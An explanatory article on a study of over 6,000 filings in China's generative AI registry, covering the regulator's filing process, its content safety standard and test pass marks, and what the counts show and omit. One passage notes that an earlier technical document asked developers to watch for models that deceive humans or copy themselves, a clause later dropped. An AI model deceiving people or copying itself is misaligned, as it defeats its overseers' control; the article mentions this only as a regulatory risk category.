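# What 6,000 registry filings show about how China's AI sector is organised

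## What is the study, and what does it claim?

Since 2023, companies in China have had to file generative AI services (those that produce text, images, audio or video) with the country's internet regulator before offering them to the public. The regulator publishes lists of the filings it has accepted, known together as the registry, which give each company's name, its province and the date. *China's AI Landscape*, by Zilan Qian, analyses more than 6,000 of these records, current to November 2025, to find out who builds AI in China, what they build and where. It appeared in January 2026 in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Qian concludes that private companies do most of the work, that the leading developers have gone in different directions, and that local governments compete for AI business with subsidies.

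### The regulator, the state and the companies

The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. It has a central office and one in each province.

Mainland China has 31 provincial governments below the central government, followed by cities, then urban districts and rural counties. Beijing and Shanghai are cities that rank as provinces, so counts "by province" list them alongside Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. Local and central policy do not always align. Fortune (2026) reported that in spring 2026 local governments were subsidising "one-person companies", solo entrepreneurs who build businesses on AI agents, while the central government warned of security holes in some of those agents.

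A state-owned enterprise is a company that the central government or a local government owns or controls. The telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom are two of the most active in AI. Universities, public laboratories, hospitals and state media also build or run AI tools. Many other companies fall between these bodies and plainly private firms because a state fund holds a stake in them, often a small one. Researchers differ on which of these companies they count as "state-affiliated".

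Eight companies matter most for Qian's argument. The first four in the table are large technology companies with established businesses, and the other four are start-ups.

| Company | Background | AI models and products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | E-commerce (Taobao), food delivery, workplace software | Qwen models, Quark browser |
| Tencent | Video games, video streaming, messaging | Hunyuan models |
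| ByteDance | Short video (Douyin), workplace software | Doubao chatbot |
| Baidu | Internet search | ERNIE models |
| DeepSeek | Start-up from Hangzhou, in Zhejiang | V3 and R1 models |
| Moonshot | Start-up from Beijing | Kimi models |
| Z.ai | Start-up, formerly Zhipu AI; shares trade in Hong Kong | GLM models |
| MiniMax | Start-up; shares trade in Hong Kong | M1 model, video and audio tools |

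DeepSeek is the best known abroad, because its R1 model of January 2025 came close to the best American systems and surprised most foreign observers. The two groups are less separate than the table suggests. In October 2026 DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026).

### Building a model and using one

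A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. A developer makes a base model by starting with random weights and training on a very large body of data. This is the expensive way to get a language model, and few companies attempt it.

Fine-tuning trains a finished base model further on a smaller, narrower set of examples, such as court judgments or medical consultations. This changes the model's weights but costs a small fraction of what the original training did.

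A company can also use a model without changing its weights. It can connect its product to a model on another company's computers through an application programming interface (API). The product sends the user's question to the model and receives the answer, and the model's owner usually charges for the traffic. If the developer has published the weights, the company can instead download the model and run it on its own machines.

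Models with published weights are called open-weight models. Many people, including Qian, call them "open source", but "open weight" is more accurate, as the Berlin research institute MERICS points out in *Artificial Intelligence*. Many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Since the success of DeepSeek and Qwen, many Chinese companies have published the weights of their own models, hoping that researchers and developers around the world will adopt them.

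Qian counts a model as "developed" if the company that filed it trained it from scratch or fine-tuned an open one, and as "deployed" if the company uses an existing model without modification, whether through an API or on its own machines. A start-up that trained a base model over many months and a small firm that fine-tuned Qwen on a few thousand legal documents would therefore both count as developers. The claim that "private companies lead development" covers fine-tuned models as well as base models.

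### The author, the money and the target

Qian studied the social science of the internet at master's level at the University of Oxford and is a programme associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab. The lab says its research aims to reduce the global risks of US-China rivalry. In *Bridge or Border*, Qian argued that forcing scientists to choose between the two countries would leave the world less able to withstand shared threats.

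The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, an American organisation that funds reporting on AI, supported the analysis with a grant. In August 2025, Tarbell was offering reporters between $1,000 and $15,000 (Roush, 2025, *Tarbell Center opens grants for AI reporting*). According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, its donors include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Future of Life Institute, which both fund work on the dangers of advanced AI. Qian thanks Tarbell for editorial independence. Still, the lab and some of Tarbell's donors work on dangers that an AI arms race would probably make worse, so they are likely to welcome evidence against the race story. Qian released both datasets behind the article, so sceptical readers can redo the counts.

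The study argues against what Qian calls the dominant narrative about Chinese AI, which describes a government-backed race with the United States to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means systems that match or exceed people at all kinds of mental work. The idea of a race to AGI has had official backing in Washington. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its *Recommendations* for a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach AGI first. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, sets out the reasoning behind such proposals: whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage, so the United States should go as fast as it can and keep advanced chips away from China. Graylin accepts that the competition is real but doubts key parts of this reasoning.

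The belief that the state leads China's AI development has some historical basis. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an earlier period in which China's central and local governments promoted AI through state planning and heavy investment, with little regulation, after a similar approach had worked for 5G mobile networks. Yu (2026) writes in *China's Approach to AI* that state control is one of the usual ways scholars describe the country's path.

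Qian was also not the first to doubt that China is in an AI race. Four months earlier, The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argued that Chinese strategy puts long-term development goals first. Qian added a count based on 6,000 registry filings.

### The three claims

The race narrative combines three beliefs: that the state runs China's AI effort, that the effort's goal is AGI, and that the whole country is working together. One of these can be true while another is false, and each of Qian's claims is mainly about one of them.

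Qian first claims that private companies, rather than the state, drive development. They have filed most of the models in Qian's data since 2023, both developed and deployed, and Qian sees no sign of this reversing. State-affiliated bodies have become more active but remain secondary. Qian also claims that few state bodies compete to build the most capable models, and that most fill gaps in infrastructure and in specialised applications that private firms ignore. One such application is CivilGPT, a model from Tongji University's civil engineering college. These claims concern who filed each model, and do not rule out that private companies built some of theirs with public money.

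On AGI, Qian argues that China's frontier developers, meaning its leading model makers of any size, are pursuing a variety of specialised products instead of converging on ever larger language models. Alibaba, for instance, builds AI into its shopping and delivery platforms, and all four of the large technology companies offer virtual humans, which can host livestreams. The exceptions are DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have concentrated on large general-purpose text models and whose founders have spoken publicly of AGI as a long-term vision. Qian calls this a minority position among frontier developers, and by number of companies it may well be, at two out of a dozen or so. But whether the exception is minor also depends on which companies they are, and DeepSeek did the most to make foreigners talk of a race.

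Five provinces account for more than 80% of all the models developed and deployed. Qian argues that local governments help to produce this concentration through fiscal competition, in which cities and districts offer companies money to develop and file models there. Qian acknowledges that wealth and talent were already concentrated in the same places. Richer governments can also afford larger rewards. If Qian is right, no single centre decides where AI companies grow. But a district that pays a company to file a model is part of the Chinese state, so the race narrative's claim that AI is "government-backed" still holds, although the backing comes from a different level of government.

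### A free-for-all or a hybrid

The article's full title calls the sector "a free-for-all, not a central plan". Qian is more careful in the text, writing that China "represents a hybrid model" that relies on neither central planning nor market forces alone.

The hybrid that Qian describes differs from a free-for-all, in which nobody steers, because local officials steer with subsidies and the central regulator decides which public services may launch. Qian also raises the possibility that the state coordinated a wave of developers who entered the market in mid-2023. In the closing paragraph, Qian says that the Chinese system is less centralised and more commercial than headlines about a race would imply, but that none of this means China is failing to build powerful AI.

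The evidence needed to refute the study depends on which wording is tested. One effective central programme would refute the title. The hybrid account is much harder to refute, because a critic would have to show that decisions in Beijing do more to determine what gets built than those of companies and local governments. Qian's data support the hybrid account better than the title, and it is the fairer version to test.

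### Earlier readings of the registry

Outsiders have been studying the registry since its first year. It began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in a feed. That December, the Carnegie Endowment (2022) worked out much of the registry's design from its online instruction manual, since the full details were not public. In 2024, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through the process. The resulting article, *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, described a second, stricter filing system for generative AI that had developed alongside the original.

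The consultancy Trivium China published *Seeking the next DeepSeek* in spring 2025. For the study, Trivium's Kendra Schaefer put every generative AI registry record up to April of that year into one spreadsheet, which held 3,739 records under 2,353 company names. Schaefer added columns for each tool's sector and its owner's ties to the state, and posted the file for anyone to use.

Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* drew on the spreadsheet, and Wired published a feature based on Trivium's data in January 2026, the same month as Qian's article. Qian says Trivium's reporting inspired the analysis, and built one of its two datasets, on generative AI services, partly from the earlier work. Later in 2026, a researcher sought funding on Manifund, a website for funding proposals, to turn one-off readings of the registry into a regular public monitor. The applicant estimated that each monthly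 batch held roughly 500 to 800 filings, compared with Schaefer's estimate of 250 to 300 about a year earlier.

Unlike Qian, Schaefer wanted to know whether China had more companies like DeepSeek, which had just drawn worldwide attention. Schaefer found a "chaotic, all-out scramble" in which large companies would rather build their own core technology than depend on a rival's. This resembles Qian's free-for-all, but Schaefer thought the competition was still mainly about general-purpose tools and had not yet moved far into particular industries, whereas Qian stresses how specialised the leading developers have become. Part of this difference may come from the samples, since Schaefer classified every record and Qian's claim covers only the leading companies.

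Qian and Schaefer both find that state filers make up a small share of the total and that five provinces dominate, but their agreement provides less confirmation than it appears to. Qian reused some of Schaefer's data, and both relied on information that companies had given the CAC and the CAC had then published.

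## How does an AI service get into China's registry?

Three sets of rules require companies to send this information to the CAC. They cover recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" and generative AI, and took effect between March 2022 and August 2023. The wording of the filing requirement hardly changed in that time, but the CAC now tests a public chatbot before accepting the filing, and the company has to wait for the result before launching the chatbot.

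### Three sets of rules

The provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect first, on 1 March 2022. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) links them to the rise of Toutiao, a news app whose algorithms weakened the Communist Party's control over which stories people saw. A provider could launch its service first, then had ten working days to submit its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposed to publish. China has many such registries, for everything from construction projects to books, and most simply give the government a record. The CAC published the first thirty algorithm filings in August 2022, including some from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

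The provisions on deep synthesis followed on 10 January 2023. They cover software that generates or alters text, images, audio or video. Tencent's research institute had promoted the term "deep synthesis" in 2020, arguing that "deepfake" stigmatised the technology. The provisions extended the filing duty to "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology to other businesses. Bit Wise found that Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model twice, as the provider of a consumer app and website and as a technical supporter for its business customers.

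OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after Chinese officials signed the deep synthesis provisions. In July 2023, the CAC and six other government bodies responded with rules specifically for generative AI, the Interim Measures (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), which took effect that August. The measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, such as a bank that gives a model only to its own staff. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file under the 2022 procedure.

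All three sets of rules limit the filing duty to services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization", which roughly means services that could sway what the public thinks or help people to organise. The CAC had used the same wording in 2018, in a document on security assessments for internet services. This duty is narrower than the one Qian describes, in which "all public-facing AI models" must go through filing before launch. A public tool that only sharpens old photographs, for example, would probably fall outside the rules' wording.

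However, officials seem to read the phrase broadly. Bit Wise found that the CAC generally expects a full filing for any generative product open to the public, and has sometimes expected one for business software too. Qian's wording is therefore a fair description of practice. But the boundary is vague, so a product missing from the registry is not necessarily illegal.

### A chatbot's two filings

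Suppose a company in Guangzhou has fine-tuned an open-weight model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out what the company has to do.

The company begins with a deep synthesis filing on the CAC's website. It first verifies its identity, then describes the algorithm and the product. It uploads a signed commitment, a statement of how it manages algorithm safety, the self-assessment report and a text for publication that explains in general terms how the algorithm works and what it is for. The CAC keeps far more than it publishes. Sheehan found in the registry's user manual that the CAC also asks which datasets the company trained the algorithm on, and whether the input includes biometric data or details of people's identity. Bit Wise's sources described this filing as relatively easy and largely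 a formality.

The generative AI service filing is much harder:

1. The company notifies the CAC's provincial office and receives a form.
2. It tests the model and writes a safety assessment report. It also prepares its service agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and bank of test questions.
3. It sends these documents to the provincial office, together with test accounts for the chatbot.
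4. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model. If they are not satisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model, then submits again.
5. The provincial office forwards a successful application to the central CAC, which reviews the documents and the technology a second time. If the central CAC approves, it issues a filing number and adds the service to its public list. If it does not, the company has to start this filing again.

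The company supplies two kinds of test account, one with its content filters on and one with them off, so officials can see both what the model itself produces and what would reach a user. Adjusting the model may take several rounds of further fine-tuning. Qian estimates that the whole process takes two to five months, so the dates in the registry lag behind the work.

Less is known about the officials' own tests. The government has not disclosed what officials ask the model, although everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected political and other content controls to come first. Some lawyers said the CAC had hired outside agencies to do the testing. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices test models or only forward the paperwork. Guangdong's office tests them, according to the Guangzhou guide.

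The CAC apparently stays involved after a service launches. Bit Wise describes ongoing contact between officials and AI companies, much like the CAC's long-standing relationship with social media platforms.

### What the safety tests measure

The company's own tests follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Some of the companies that have to pass the tests, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, helped draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

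The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight come under "socialist core values", including pornography, violence and incitement to subvert state power. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

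Before collecting training data from a source, a company has to check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, which it can use to screen training data, users' questions and the model's answers. The main pass marks are these:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
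| Manual check of training data | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Software check of training data | 10% of each type of data | 98% acceptable |
| General test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

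Without the last test, a company could do well by making its model refuse every political question. The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health. A model for a single field, such as law or civil engineering, may leave out unrelated topics, but it must then refuse questions about them.

None of these marks measures how capable a model is. The standard directs companies to work on accuracy and helpfulness but sets no minimum score for either. A filing number is therefore evidence that the regulator found a model's output acceptable, and even a mediocre model can get one.

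The standard also barely addresses the dangers that people usually associate with AGI. A February 2024 technical document, on which the standard builds, included an instruction for developers to watch for models that could deceive humans, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons. The passage was missing from a draft of the standard that May, as Bit Wise pointed out in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. None of the 31 risks in the final version deals specifically with these dangers.

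It is harder to judge how strict the tests are in practice. The standard is recommended, not legally binding, and companies run the tests themselves. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements to trace the origin of training data were difficult to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing has argued that companies can hide data that breaks the rules. CSET also doubts that the stricter requirements can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

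However, provincial offices often demand better scores than the standard does, according to NetEase, a technology company that sells help with compliance and so gains if filing sounds difficult. It advises companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and to aim for a model that refuses at least 97% of the questions it should refuse. A company that fakes its own results still has to get its model past the officials, so false claims about answers are probably riskier than false claims about training data.

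### Apps that use a filed model

An app that only calls a filed model can take an easier route called application registration. Suppose a language school adds to its app a conversation tutor that sends each message to Qwen through an API. Alibaba has already completed the full filing for Qwen, so the school only has to register the tutor with its local CAC office. The Guangzhou guide requires much of the same paperwork, including test accounts, but not a safety assessment report. If the application succeeds, the tutor receives an "online number" instead of a filing number.

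This route is open only to products that call a filed model directly. If the school first fine-tuned Qwen on its own lessons, it would be offering a different model and, by that wording, would need the full filing.

Foreign companies can also use application registration. Sabio, in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, advises them to build their Chinese products around a model that has already completed its filing. The CAC tends to be more cautious when it reviews products that depend on software or servers abroad, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners.

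For a time, it was unclear whether Chinese models built on foreign ones, such as Meta's Llama, could be registered. A clause in the February 2024 document directed companies building on someone else's base model to choose one that had completed a filing. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models, while some lawyers thought a company could still register if it fine-tuned the model enough and showed that the result met the requirements. The May 2024 draft removed the clause.

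Application registration has grown faster than full filing. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the full filing and local offices had registered 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Ten months later the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (20 November 2026).

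### Registration or licence?

The Chinese word for filing, 备案, normally means giving the government information for its records. Scholars disagree about whether it still describes what happens to generative AI. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many AI companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launching. On her account, companies decide what to launch and the CAC keeps a list. Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun to treat the process "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. That would mean the CAC can keep a product off the market.

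Accounts that lawyers gave Bit Wise between April and June 2024 suggest that Zhang's description fits the deep synthesis filing, which is mostly paperwork, while Sheehan's fits the generative AI service filing, which involves rounds of testing. The two are easy to confuse because the Interim Measures refer only to the 2022 procedure, under which companies could file after launch. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

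There is no reliable pass rate, because nobody formally fails and the CAC publishes only the successful filings. According to the lawyers, a company whose model falls short adjusts it and tries again, and some companies may repeat this for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models, of which about 45% had completed the filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, some of which may never have planned a public launch.

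For public chatbots, Sheehan's view is the more convincing one, because officials see the model before the public does and can keep it offline until the company changes it. Even application registration is more than a notification, since a company receives its online number only after a review. Requirements are lighter for business products, and Bit Wise thought some companies might respond by focusing on business customers or by launching abroad while they waited for approval at home.

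The CAC has since made the process lighter for some companies. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the thorough review for riskier models. That August the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' costs. Application registration partly does this, because officials do not have to examine the same model in full for every app that uses it. The full review is still common. The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, compared with a total of 190 by August 2024.

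### Phones, companions and unfiled apps

Three of those 133 services run on mobile phones. An ordinary chatbot runs on servers, where the company can screen every message, but a model stored on a phone can work without an internet connection. The 2025 standard requires such a phone to carry its own keyword filter and keep safety logs. The filter must update its keywords regularly when the phone is online, and users must activate the service through an official channel.

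Another of the 133 is a "human-like interactive service", a category that China began to regulate on 15 July 2026. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reports that the CAC and four other departments issued the measures jointly. The measures cover AI that imitates a human personality and maintains an emotional relationship with the user, such as a virtual partner. They generally exempt customer service bots and work assistants, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun.

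Providers of these services, such as companion apps, must send the provincial CAC office a security assessment when they launch a service, when new technology substantially changes it, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They must also check users' ages and may not offer virtual intimate relationships to minors. If a user threatens suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

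Draft rules from April 2026 would require virtual humans to carry a visible "digital human" label for as long as they are on screen.

Under the CAC's November notice, apps already on the market must also display the name of the model behind them and its filing or online number, either prominently in the app or on its details page. Anyone can then compare the number with the public lists.

App stores help enforce the rules. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT. It told developers that they lacked the permits required for deep synthesis (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). Yin and colleagues write that app stores must now verify compliance before they list a service.

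The CAC can also take down unfiled services in enforcement sweeps. Yin and colleagues consider this most likely when a service has many users or produces illegal content. A small, inoffensive product could probably operate without a filing for some time. They also mention that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, faces criminal prosecution, but the charge concerns pornographic content the AI generated, so the case is weak evidence of the penalty for failing to file.

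## What do the 6,000 records count, and what do they leave out?

About 85% of the 6,000 records are deep synthesis filings, which involve little more than paperwork. Generative AI services that had passed the CAC's tests, and registered apps that use them, totalled just over 900 in November 2025, when Qian's data end. The findings about private companies and provinces appear to come from this smaller group rather than from all 6,000 records, because Qian uses the deep synthesis filings mainly to compare a few leading developers.

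### The two datasets

Qian calls the smaller dataset "AIGC", for AI-generated content. It covers generative AI services, and Qian uses it to show which major models exist in China and who made them. It classes each entry as a model developed or a model deployed, which closely resembles the CAC's distinction between services that complete the full filing and apps that only have to register because they call a filed model. Consistent with this, Qian estimates a shorter review for deployed models, at two to three months instead of two to five.

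The larger dataset, "DSA", covers deep synthesis algorithms. Many of its entries cover a single function inside a product. Alibaba's workplace app DingTalk, for example, has an entry for an algorithm that writes the minutes of a video call. A company with many products can have dozens of entries.

Qian leaves out the CAC's list of recommendation algorithms because those algorithms do not generate content. That makes sense for a study of generative AI, but it means the "AI landscape" of the title excludes the software that picks the next video on Douyin, which is also AI and reaches an enormous audience.

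The article does not give the number of rows in either dataset. Qian warns that, because time and staff were limited, both are "not perfectly cleaned" and may be missing some records. The AIGC dataset also includes any mistakes in the entries Qian took from Trivium China's spreadsheet.

### What a row contains

Trivium China copied every field that the CAC had released: the filing number, approval date, tool name, owner and province. Some records also have a brief description, a label for business or consumer use, and the app or website where people can find the tool. For example, the education company TAL filed a mathematics model under the number Beijing-MathGPT-20231016, which combines the place, the name and what looks like a date.

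None of these fields gives a model's size, the computing power behind it or the model it is based on, so a row doesn't show whether a company trained its own base model or fine-tuned someone else's. In the spring of 2025, 971 tools had "large model" in their names. Schaefer guessed that most were lightly fine-tuned copies of models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama.

The rows also don't show how much each service is used. A chatbot with tens of millions of users takes up one row, as does a hospital's appointment assistant. China had 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, more than twice as many as six months earlier, according to Cao (2025), in *China bolsters governance as AI usage, popularity rise*. The number of filed services rose by less than half in that time.

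The columns Schaefer added on sectors and state ties are estimates. Schaefer asked DeepSeek to assign each tool to a single sector, then reviewed 500 of its choices and found them fairly accurate. To find owners with state ties, Schaefer ran batches of company names through Chinese government databases and checked a sample of the results. Schaefer called the findings preliminary and expected small errors. The text contains at least one error. It lists a total of 75 records for the three state telecom operators, but their separate figures (41, 38 and six) add up to 85.

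### How the totals add up

The CAC regularly announces how many generative AI services have completed the full filing and how many apps have registered. These notices leave out deep synthesis, so the size of the deep synthesis list in November 2025 has to be worked out by subtraction.

The starting point is Trivium China's spreadsheet, which in April 2025 held 3,234 deep synthesis records and 505 records of generative AI services. Only 346 services had officially been filed by 31 March, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The other 159 were probably registered apps, since that number falls between the official registration totals of 105 at the end of 2024 and 233 at the end of June 2025. The June figure is from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025).

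GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025) reported 611 filed services and 306 registered apps as of 1 November 2025, a total of 917. If Qian had just over 6,000 records in all, about 5,100 must have been deep synthesis filings.

| Type of record | April 2025 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep synthesis filings | 3,234 | about 5,100 (by subtraction) |
| Generative AI services filed | 346 | 611 |
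| Applications registered | 159 (by subtraction) | 306 |
| Total | 3,739 | just over 6,000 |

The total also roughly matches a projection from Trivium China's figures. At Schaefer's estimated rate of 250 to 300 tools a month, the total would have reached between 5,500 and 6,100 after seven or eight more months. Qian's count is near the top of that range, so growth probably held steady or sped up slightly.

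These monthly averages hide large jumps because the CAC releases deep synthesis filings in batches. Feng's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms* describes a batch from August 2024, the second-largest up to that time, which included products from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the American computer maker HP. A monthly chart of these filings would show a spike that month even if companies had applied at a constant rate.

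The arithmetic matters most for Qian's claims about who builds AI and where. If the AIGC dataset follows the official lists, those claims rest on about 600 developed models and 300 deployed ones. This is still a large sample, and close to a complete list of the public services that had passed review. But when Qian divides it by province, year and type of owner, some groups become so small that a handful of hospitals or banks can look like a trend.

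### One model, several records

Baidu's ERNIE has at least three records. Bit Wise found two deep synthesis filings, one for consumers and one for businesses, and Xinhua mentions a generative AI filing under the name ERNIE Bot.

Subsidiaries add more records. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 in April 2025, more than any other group. The delivery service Ele.me had registered an assistant for restaurants, the shopping site Tmall a customer service chatbot, and the logistics company Cainiao its own large model. Schaefer thought the 2,353 names in the data represented only about 2,000 separate companies. NetEase had 37 records, mostly for its many apps, and DeepSeek had three.

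By contrast, the records undercount model versions. Qian points out that the registry lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. In 2025 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot together released more than a dozen new models, but the generative AI list still had only one entry each for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The deep synthesis filings should have captured updates, but only a few developers ever refiled, in 2022 and 2023. Updates still rarely appear; in September and October 2026 the CAC reported 133 new filings and one change to an existing filing.

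How many models a company seems to have thus depends heavily on which lists a researcher uses. Qian's figures for individual companies seem to come from the generative AI list alone, while Trivium China counted both lists together:

| Company | Models, generative AI list only (Qian, November 2025) | Records, both lists (Trivium China, April 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China Mobile | 3 | 41 |
| China Telecom | 5 | 38 |
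| Inspur, a state-owned IT group | 7 | 28 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 3 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 3 |

Inspur has more filings than China Mobile on the generative AI list but fewer on the combined lists. This is because China Mobile has put AI into many products, from ringtone generators to car assistants, and most of these need only a deep synthesis filing. The generative AI list is therefore better for identifying who has a model, and the combined lists are better for identifying who has put AI into the most products. Neither is a good measure of quality. Some local governments also pay companies to file, which further distorts both counts.

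### What the lists leave out

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so the records omit companies that gave up after months of testing and those still waiting. If small firms give up more often than large ones, which seems likely given the cost of the tests, the lists overstate how much established companies dominate the sector.

Qian mentions three other gaps: tools that companies use only internally, research with no public product (including military research), and services that Chinese companies offer only abroad. Military systems are state projects, so their absence lowers the state's apparent share of AI work. Products for foreign customers come mostly from private companies, so leaving them out probably raises it. Omitting internal tools could raise or lower it, since banks, factories and ministries all have them. The registry therefore shows the state's share of AI that the public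 can use, not its share of all Chinese AI work.

The registry also doesn't clearly separate internal tools from public services. Trivium China found a filing for Kunlun, a model that the state oil company PetroChina uses for geological research and office work. State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, filed a model that helps manage the grid. Neither sounds like a service that could sway public opinion. Some companies evidently file models they might not have had to, so not every record should be treated as a consumer product.

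The official totals appear to count every service that has ever completed the filing process, including those that have since closed. The rules cited in the Guangzhou guide require companies to cancel a filing when they withdraw a service. But from the end of 2025 to October 2026, every total that the CAC announced equals the previous total plus the new entries, with nothing subtracted. Schaefer described the 3,739 tools as "operating in China", but some of them had probably shut down by then.

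Even a company still in business may have changed what it does. The start-up 01.AI first offered AI services to consumers. According to Qian, since early 2025 it has mainly helped businesses build workflows using DeepSeek's models. Its early filings show how it entered the market but contain little information about its current work.

### The official count to October 2026

The CAC's totals run to 31 October 2026, a year beyond Qian's data. The table shows how many entries each list gained in each period, with the monthly average in brackets.

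| Period | Services filed | Applications registered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to March 2025 | 44 (15) | 54 (18) |
| April to June 2025 | 93 (31) | 74 (25) |
| July and August 2025 | 99 (50) | 38 (19) |
| September and October 2025 | 73 (37) | 35 (18) |
| November and December 2025 | 137 (69) | 129 (65) |
| January and February 2026 | 48 (24) | 46 (23) |
| March and April 2026 | 72 (36) | 49 (25) |
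| May and June 2026 | 120 (60) | 68 (34) |
| July and August 2026 | 124 (62) | 133 (67) |
| September and October 2026 | 133 (67) | 224 (112) |

Some of the 2025 figures come from subtracting one total from another, and the registration figures for the first half of that year depend on the estimate of 159 for March. The figures for early 2026 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and, for March and April, from a later entry with the same title. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported the summer figures in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

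Both lists have grown faster in 2026. In the first ten months, companies completed 497 full filings, compared with 309 in the same months of 2025, and registrations rose from 201 to 520. Since July, more apps have registered than services have filed, for the first time since the first quarter of 2025. When Qian's data ended, there were two filed services for every registered app. A year later there were 1.3, with 1,245 services and 955 apps.

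In April 2025, Schaefer expected companies to build fewer general-purpose models and compete through applications instead. The records partly support this forecast, since registered apps have multiplied. Full filings have not slowed, but they include models fine-tuned for a single field, so we can't tell from the totals whether fewer companies are attempting a general-purpose model.

The CAC has also started to list some new kinds of service, but they explain little of the growth. In July 2026 it announced seven services that run on phones, including Apple's AI features, Apple Intelligence (网信北京, *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告*, 2026). It added three more phone services and one "human-like" service in the autumn, bringing the total to 11 of the 257 filings between July and October.

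The monthly figures depend on how quickly officials process filings as well as how many companies apply. Beijing's city government said in February 2026 that it had cut the average filing time to two months by offering companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). When an office speeds up, it clears some of its backlog, and approvals jump for a while even if no more companies apply. Faster offices also make their provinces look more advanced, because the same model would appear on the list sooner in Beijing than in a province that takes five months.

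Local offices also announce registrations in batches. In November 2026 Beijing published 106 at once, according to a headline that ran beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). That is almost half the number registered nationwide in September and October.

Later counts may not be directly comparable with these. On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single website for filing generative AI, deep synthesis and other algorithms, as well as blockchain services, and closed the older algorithm and blockchain systems the same day. It said the public would be able to look up filings there. If the site links each company's records, researchers may find it easier to remove duplicates.

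### Was there a surge after DeepSeek-R1?

Qian finds that deployments surged about three months after R1's release in January 2025, and new models about six months after it. Qian connects both surges to R1, as companies rushed to put DeepSeek into their products and rival developers hurried to release their own models.

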